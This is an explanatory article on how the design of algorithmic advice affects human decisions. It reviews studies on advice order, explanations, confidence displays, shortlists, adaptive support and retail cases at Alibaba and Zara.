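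In a follow-up, 1,496 people played with the algorithm's tip, and some also got an incentive to follow it during the first two rounds without the chef. Paying people raised compliance in the final round by 18%, even though the payments had stopped by then. But it saved only 0.4 steps in a game that took about 37. Paying people and also telling them that successful players followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved 0.01 steps. The message alone raised compliance by 8% and had no reliable effect on performance. Bastani and colleagues think people often ignore a tip because they can't see how to fit it into the rest of their work, a problem that payment doesn't fix.

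### Thinking before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own judgement first can make them more selective about advice. People who see the advice immediately may look only for reasons to agree, whereas those who have already committed to an answer have to confront any disagreement. Their first answers also help the designer estimate where their judgement adds something. But this takes extra time, and people may defend their first answer. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study worked in this order and still rejected more than a third of the correct advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice helped physicians whether it came before or after their own judgement, so the order may matter less than the quality of the advice.

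A related design shows advice only when the user asks for it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier evidence that this makes people less likely to accept wrong advice. In their own study, participants recruited online chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and health problems. The researchers also measured need for cognition, a personality trait describing how willing someone is to think hard when they don't have to. When advice was available on request, people low in this trait asked for it 21% of the time and people high in it 52% of the time. For the first group, offering advice on request was therefore close to giving none, so they missed good advice as well as bad.

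Users may dislike designs that make them think. Buçinca and colleagues note that earlier research found a trade-off between how well such designs work and how much people like them. This matters more in an office than in a short experiment, because people in an office can stop using a tool they find tiresome.

### Explanations

An explanation should let people check whether the advice makes sense, but the reason it gives can be true without supporting the conclusion. In the exercise task, the AI might correctly recommend pilates to someone who wants to become more flexible, explaining that pilates improves flexibility. When it wrongly recommends running instead, it might explain that running would let them exercise as intensely as they can. Someone who checks only that this is true will accept the wrong advice. In the studies of professionals described earlier, visual explanations did not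 protect clinicians from biased predictions, and sources made both right and wrong answers more persuasive.

Another option is to show the explanation without the recommendation, so that people have to reach their own conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 964 people. Among those low in need for cognition, people who saw only explanations did better on later questions they answered without AI than people who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04). But they were more likely to give the wrong answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.04).

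This combination is surprising because researchers had assumed that people who engage with an explanation would both learn more and resist bad advice. Perhaps people thought about the misleading explanations and found them convincing. But the evidence is thin, since both results are only just significant, neither appeared among people high in need for cognition, and the experiment found no overall difference in learning between its six kinds of support.

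### Confidence and shortlists

If people can see how confident an algorithm is, they can rely on it more when it is likely to be right. They also need a reasonable idea of how likely they are to be right themselves. In the online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the AI's probability helped people who decided every case, but they were overconfident in their own information, which kept them slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

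A shortlist avoids part of this problem because the user doesn't have to decide how far to trust the algorithm. Suppose a doctor who considers ten possible diagnoses is right 60% of the time. Software narrows them to three, which include the correct one in 95% of cases, and when it is included she picks it 75% of the time. Her accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%. If the software gave only its best guess, accuracy would fall to the software's own rate, say 65%. The list therefore has to be short enough to remove distractions but long enough for the doctor to contribute.

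In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which each decision affects the next. They find that people make better decisions when an AI limits the actions they can take at each step.

A doctor who has to choose from the list can't act on information the software lacks. She will be wrong in the 5% of cases where the list omits the correct diagnosis, even if something the patient told her makes the answer obvious. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output, so a compulsory shortlist may not be lawful there. If she can choose a diagnosis outside the list, she again has to judge when to trust the software.

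### Teaching people where the algorithm fails

Training can give people a rule for when to override an algorithm, such as "ignore the risk score if the defendant has an out-of-state record". Some indirect evidence suggests that this knowledge helps. In the hiring experiment, online participants who understood their algorithm benefited more from complementary advice. Colorado's child protection workers, who made good use of their risk score, knew what it left out. Neither study randomised training, so neither shows how much training would help.

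Knowing where an algorithm makes mistakes can become harmful after an update, as it did for the judge who kept overriding the algorithm on out-of-state cases after its errors had shifted to other cases. Teaching people which facts the algorithm never receives is safer, because the information it receives changes less often than its pattern of mistakes. When that pattern does change, the organisation should tell users before they start using the new version.

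### Support that adapts to the user

Because people respond differently to the same design, a system could choose the kind of support for each person and case. Buçinca and colleagues built one that chooses among no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, and a recommendation on request.

They first gave 142 people these kinds of support more or less at random. For each question, the system recorded five things:

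- the person's need for cognition
- which factor decided the question, such as safety or the fictional person's goal
- whether the AI was right
- how well the person had done on similar questions
- how well the person had done at the start without help

Together these describe 64 possible situations. In each one, the system estimated the reward from each kind of support, where

reward = (1 − λ) × (correct now) + λ × (correct on a later question without help).

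The system optimizes only for immediate accuracy when λ is 0 and only for learning when λ is 1. When λ is 0, it in effect chooses whichever kind of support had the best accuracy record in that situation. With 24 assisted questions per person, the data contained only about 13 decisions for each combination of situation and support, so many of these accuracy estimates must have been rough.

The researchers then tested the system on new participants.

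| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Support optimised for accuracy | Better than always showing a recommendation and explanation | Better than that, explanations only, or random support |
| Group in which person and AI beat either alone | High need for cognition (75%) | Low need for cognition (77%) |
| Support optimised for learning | Low-need group learned more than with accuracy-optimised support, but no more than with constant recommendations | No reliable difference |

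Immediate accuracy improved in both experiments for people high and low in need for cognition, which is encouraging given how little data the system had. Complementarity was less consistent, with a different group achieving it in each experiment. The weak results for learning are disappointing if adaptive support is meant to prevent the loss of skill, but the second experiment took people only about 14 minutes, which is little time to learn.

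A much bigger problem with the accuracy result is that the researchers gave the system information about whether the AI was right, and it learned to withhold help mostly when the AI was wrong. With only two answers to choose from, a system with that information could simply give the correct one. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice. The experiments are best read as an estimate of what adaptive support could achieve with almost ideal information about the AI's mistakes.

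Even then, people missed much of the possible gain. In the first experiment, participants high in need for cognition got 59% right without AI. If they had answered correctly whenever the AI was right and kept to 59% when it was wrong, they would have scored 88% instead of 75%. Withholding bad advice doesn't solve people's failure to use good advice.

Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports that Buçinca sees implications for laws such as the AI Act, which assume that adding a person will reduce an algorithm's errors. The experiments give some reason to doubt that assumption, because the usual combination of a recommendation and an explanation did worse than support that varied. They don't show that a judge or doctor would respond the same way.

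A workplace may also have no earlier data on its users. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support suits her as she works. It has to try forms that may turn out to be worse for her, so it is easier to justify where early mistakes do little harm. It also has to keep learning, because the support that suits a beginner may not suit her a year later.

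### Fitting advice to the people who use it

Alibaba changed the packing instructions its algorithm gave warehouse workers rather than changing how the workers responded. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. At other times the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly or not worth the effort. The company should improve the algorithm's information where workers know more and simplify the instructions where they are too complicated.

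Adjusting the instructions in advance for packages that workers were likely to move to a larger box reduced both overrides and packing time. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, so the result is good evidence that the adjustments caused the improvement. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

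The lower override rate doesn't show that workers trusted the algorithm more, because the new instructions were closer to what they would have done anyway. The time saved is better evidence of a benefit. But workers had kept the recommended box for about 70% of these packages under the old algorithm, so many of the adjustments were probably unnecessary. If the company retrains the algorithm on workers' responses to the new instructions, it should also check that the recommendations don't keep shifting toward workers' choices in ways that use more and larger boxes.

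Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, changed how it presented price recommendations to managers without changing the recommendations themselves. Its country managers set prices for clearance sales, and in a 2008 pilot, software that recommended prices raised revenue by almost 6%. After Zara fully introduced the software in 2010, managers often ignored it. According to *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), they were still using their old rule of thumb, which focused on how soon stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that stock would take to sell was associated with a 2.3% higher chance that managers would depart from the recommendation.

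Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the software was trying to maximise, but this had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. Franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Managers of company-owned stores, who had already started paying attention to the measure, increased theirs only slightly, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that overall revenue also rose.

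These managers were professionals making real decisions over several years, so the result is more relevant to other employers than one from a game. But Zara made the two changes one after the other and did not assign them at random. The researchers compared trends before and after the changes, so something else that affected franchises at the same time could have caused part of the increase.

To estimate roughly what such a change is worth, suppose the software raises clearance revenue by 6% when managers follow every recommendation, and by proportionately less when they follow fewer. An extra 9.5 points of adherence would then raise clearance revenue by about 0.6%. A company could compare this gain with the cost of the new display, and with the gain from improving the recommendations while keeping the current display.

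That calculation assumes that the recommendations managers newly follow are as valuable as the average one. If managers had been rejecting the worst recommendations, the gain would be smaller and might be a loss. A company can test this by blocking a random selection of overrides and comparing the results with those of the overrides it allows. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran such an experiment on managers' price changes, covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the business risk, they blocked only changes that an algorithm predicted would do relatively badly, so the experiment can't show whether the managers' other changes were worth keeping.
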